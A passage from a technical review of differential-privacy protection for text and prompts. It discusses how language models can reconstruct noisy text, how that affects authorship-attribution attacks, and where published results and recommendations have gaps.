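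### Repairs that the server makes

The scrambled-letter method leaves all the repair to the remote model. It relies on sensitive words being rare and therefore hard to guess. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* acknowledges that the method's privacy guarantee is weak for ordinary words, but treats this as an advantage because the server is supposed to restore those words.

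The paper illustrates the weakness with ten family members who live together and are either all susceptible to a disease or all not. If each gives a randomized answer that is truthful 75% of the time, one answer changes an observer's odds by a factor of 3, and seven answers one way with three the other change them by a factor of 81. The letters of a common word are correlated in a similar way, unlike the characters of a random record number.

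Most sensitive words fall between these two cases. In the medical records, the models restored full names less often than single names, and street names less often than cities and states, which come from a short list. They restored hospital names more often than street names, because many hospital names follow the pattern "X Memorial Hospital". A hospital's name can be as revealing as a street name if the hospital treats only one kind of illness.

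An attacker with a list of candidates needs much less information from the text to identify someone. The paper gives the example of a patient called Chervy whose name becomes "Ch%r$y". "Cherry" and "Charly" fit the surviving letters as well as "Chervy" does, so a model with only the text can't tell which is right. At ε = 5.5, each surviving letter makes a matching name about 245 times as likely as a name that doesn't match there, so "Sherry", which has the wrong first letter, is a poor guess. An attacker with a list of the clinic's patients that includes Chervy but not Cherry or Charly would almost certainly find the right name. The paper treats access to such a list as a different threat model, but a provider often has the user's account name, contacts or earlier conversations.

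The researchers found no consistent connection between word frequency and the gap between sensitive and ordinary words. They concluded that the surrounding sentence matters more, because it narrows the choice for ordinary words but usually not for names. If so, a rare diagnosis would get little protection when it appears next to its symptoms and usual drug.

The protection also depends on which model does the restoring. The paper recommends ε = 5.5 with GPT-4o mini and ε = 6 with Llama-3.1 8B, because the weaker Llama needs cleaner text to produce summaries of similar quality. It advises choosing ε by testing against a strong model. But a provider that stores noisy prompts can try to restore the same text with every new model. GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024, so its failure to restore a name doesn't show that the name is safe from a current model.

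DEL's soft prompt, a different kind of server-side repair, makes the model better at predicting each clean token from the noisy tokens before it. This helps the user, but the predictions can also serve as the prior in a Bayesian attack. At μ = 52, the perplexity of 16.8 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 6%, before using that token's own noisy vector. An attacker who considers all of Llama's 128,256 tokens equally likely starts from 0.0008%.

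Gu and colleagues tested the nearest-token attack and one in which BERT guesses each hidden token from its neighbours. Neither attack combines the model's prediction with the noisy vector, as BeamClean does, although the provider has everything it needs to do so. The recovery rates of 2% to 20% in their comparison of DEL with other methods therefore probably underestimate how much a provider could recover if it wanted to read the text.

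### Reconstruction as an attack and as a defence

Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, tested what happens when a language model tries to undo the noise. They used SanText+, *1-Diffractor*, the noise-and-search method and its Mahalanobis variant. Their texts were 17,295 Yelp reviews by ten authors, 709 posts by 50 people on a mental health forum, and 12,283 emails by 28 employees of the American energy company Enron.

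Every text in a collection had the same total privacy budget, as in *Spend Your Budget Wisely*. Here the total was a base ε per word multiplied by the average text length. Yelp reviews average 209 words, so base values of 1, 10 and 20 for noise and search gave totals of 208, 2,086 and 4,172.

The attack needs no training. The attacker takes three texts similar to the targets, perturbs them with the same method and budget, and shows a language model each noisy version with its original. The attacker then asks the model to restore each target. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were run on all three collections, and two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, on the forum posts and emails.

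Meisenbacher and colleagues then trained classifiers to identify each text's author, some on the original texts and others on texts treated the same way as the targets. On the originals, the classifiers named the right author for 95% of the reviews and 38% of the emails. The table shows their success before and after GPT-4o mini reconstructed the texts.

| Texts and method | Base ε | Trained on originals: before → after | Trained on treated texts: before → after |
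|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, noise and search | 1 | 20.2% → 11.3% | 73.5% → 25.6% |
| Yelp, noise and search | 20 | 55.9% → 52.5% | 84.0% → 76.5% |
| Yelp, *1-Diffractor* | 0.1 | 46.9% → 59.1% | 88.4% → 80.8% |
| Enron, noise and search | 1 | 7.0% → 9.9% | 20.9% → 12.7% |
| Enron, noise and search | 20 | 14.7% → 29.5% | 33.3% → 31.2% |
| Enron, *1-Diffractor* | 0.1 | 8.7% → 29.2% | 26.6% → 24.5% |

Reconstruction helped the classifiers trained on original texts in every Enron setting, probably because it made garbled text resemble normal email again. It also helped them in five of six tests with *1-Diffractor* on Yelp. The classifiers trained on treated texts did worse after reconstruction in nearly every setting. They had learned to recognize the traces of an author's style that survived the noise, and the model had replaced many of those traces with its own wording.

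The effect of denoising on the attack depended on the model. On Yelp reviews perturbed by noise and search at ε = 1, Gemini's reconstructions raised the success of the classifier trained on original texts from 20% to 24%, while GPT-4o mini's lowered it to 11%. Open models made the attack about as effective as closed ones did. Llama's versions of the emails at ε = 20 raised that classifier's success from 15% to 30%.

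We can learn little about privacy from the tests on mental health posts. The classifiers trained on treated posts named the right author about 24% of the time in every test, apparently because they had learned to always name the most frequent author. The classifiers trained on original posts also scored 24% on the originals. They scored 11% to 18% on posts perturbed by noise and search or its Mahalanobis variant, and 21% to 25% after GPT-4o mini reconstructed the perturbed posts. Their scores may have risen only because they went back to naming the most frequent author.

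One email shows why reconstruction can protect an author. The writer has talked to Karen about a weekend in Bolinas after a friend's birthday and suggests dinner with David and Nina. With noise and search at ε = 1, only "b-day" and "bolinas" remained recognizable, and GPT-4o mini rewrote the result as a fluent paragraph about Collingwood fans, a prosciutto party and pesticides in Colorado. At ε = 20, its reconstruction kept Karen, Bolinas, David and Nina but added Flag Day and a trip to the mountains on the eleventh. SanText+ at ε = 3 produced text about a man called Hannibal with a terrible headache.

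At strict budgets, the model bases its reconstruction mostly on the false words that the noise introduced. At loose budgets, enough true words survive for it to reconstruct the real events. Reconstruction increased similarity to the original in almost every test, but usually by less than moving to the next larger budget did. For Yelp with the noise and search method, it raised similarity from 0.17 to 0.24 at ε = 1, while the unreconstructed text at ε = 10 scored 0.45.

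Meisenbacher and colleagues recommend that data owners run the reconstruction themselves before release. They suggest perturbing the texts at a fairly low ε, testing several language models, and publishing the output of the model that best balances privacy and usefulness. By the post-processing rule, a model given only the noisy text can't weaken the privacy guarantee. Releasing the reconstruction instead of the noisy text also can't help an attacker who could have run the same model, and it can make attacks much less accurate. On the Yelp reviews at ε = 1, the best classifier in the table identified 74% of the authors from the noisy reviews and 26% from the reconstructed ones. Reconstruction also changes the number of words, which hides the length of the original.

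But the recipe has gaps. Choosing a model by comparing its output with the originals uses the private data, so the choice itself is not post-processing. The three example pairs contain original texts, so an owner who takes them from the private collection and sends them to a commercial model would disclose them. Using public examples and running an open model on the owner's computer would avoid this. Meisenbacher and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may have seen the Yelp reviews and Enron emails in training, since both are public.

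The evidence on usefulness is weaker than the evidence on privacy. Sentiment classification was about 93% accurate on nearly all the perturbed and reconstructed reviews, roughly what always answering "positive" would give. On the forum posts, reconstruction usually made it harder to tell which problem a post was about. With noise and search at ε = 1, accuracy dropped from 63% to 54%, compared with 72% on the original posts.

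Meisenbacher and colleagues also compute a single score by subtracting the share of the attacker's success that remains from the share of usefulness that remains. They report that reconstruction matched or improved this score in all 18 comparisons with the better-prepared attacker. But the scores for reconstructed forum posts appear to use the accuracy from before reconstruction. For the example with 54% accuracy, the score should be −0.25 by their formula, but the paper's reported score is −0.12, the same as for the unreconstructed posts. The lower success of the Yelp and Enron attackers doesn't depend on this calculation.

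Advice for publishing a collection of texts doesn't transfer easily to prompts. An owner who releases thousands of reviews may accept some false ones if the overall pattern survives, but a user needs an answer to one particular question. Reconstructing the prompt before sending it would make it fluent, which would hide from the remote model any sign of which details are unreliable. It would also break repairs like DP-MIND's, which need each noisy word to correspond to an original one. A user who asked for help planning the birthday weekend would get advice about a prosciutto party, and the device would have no table matching noisy words to the originals with which to correct it.
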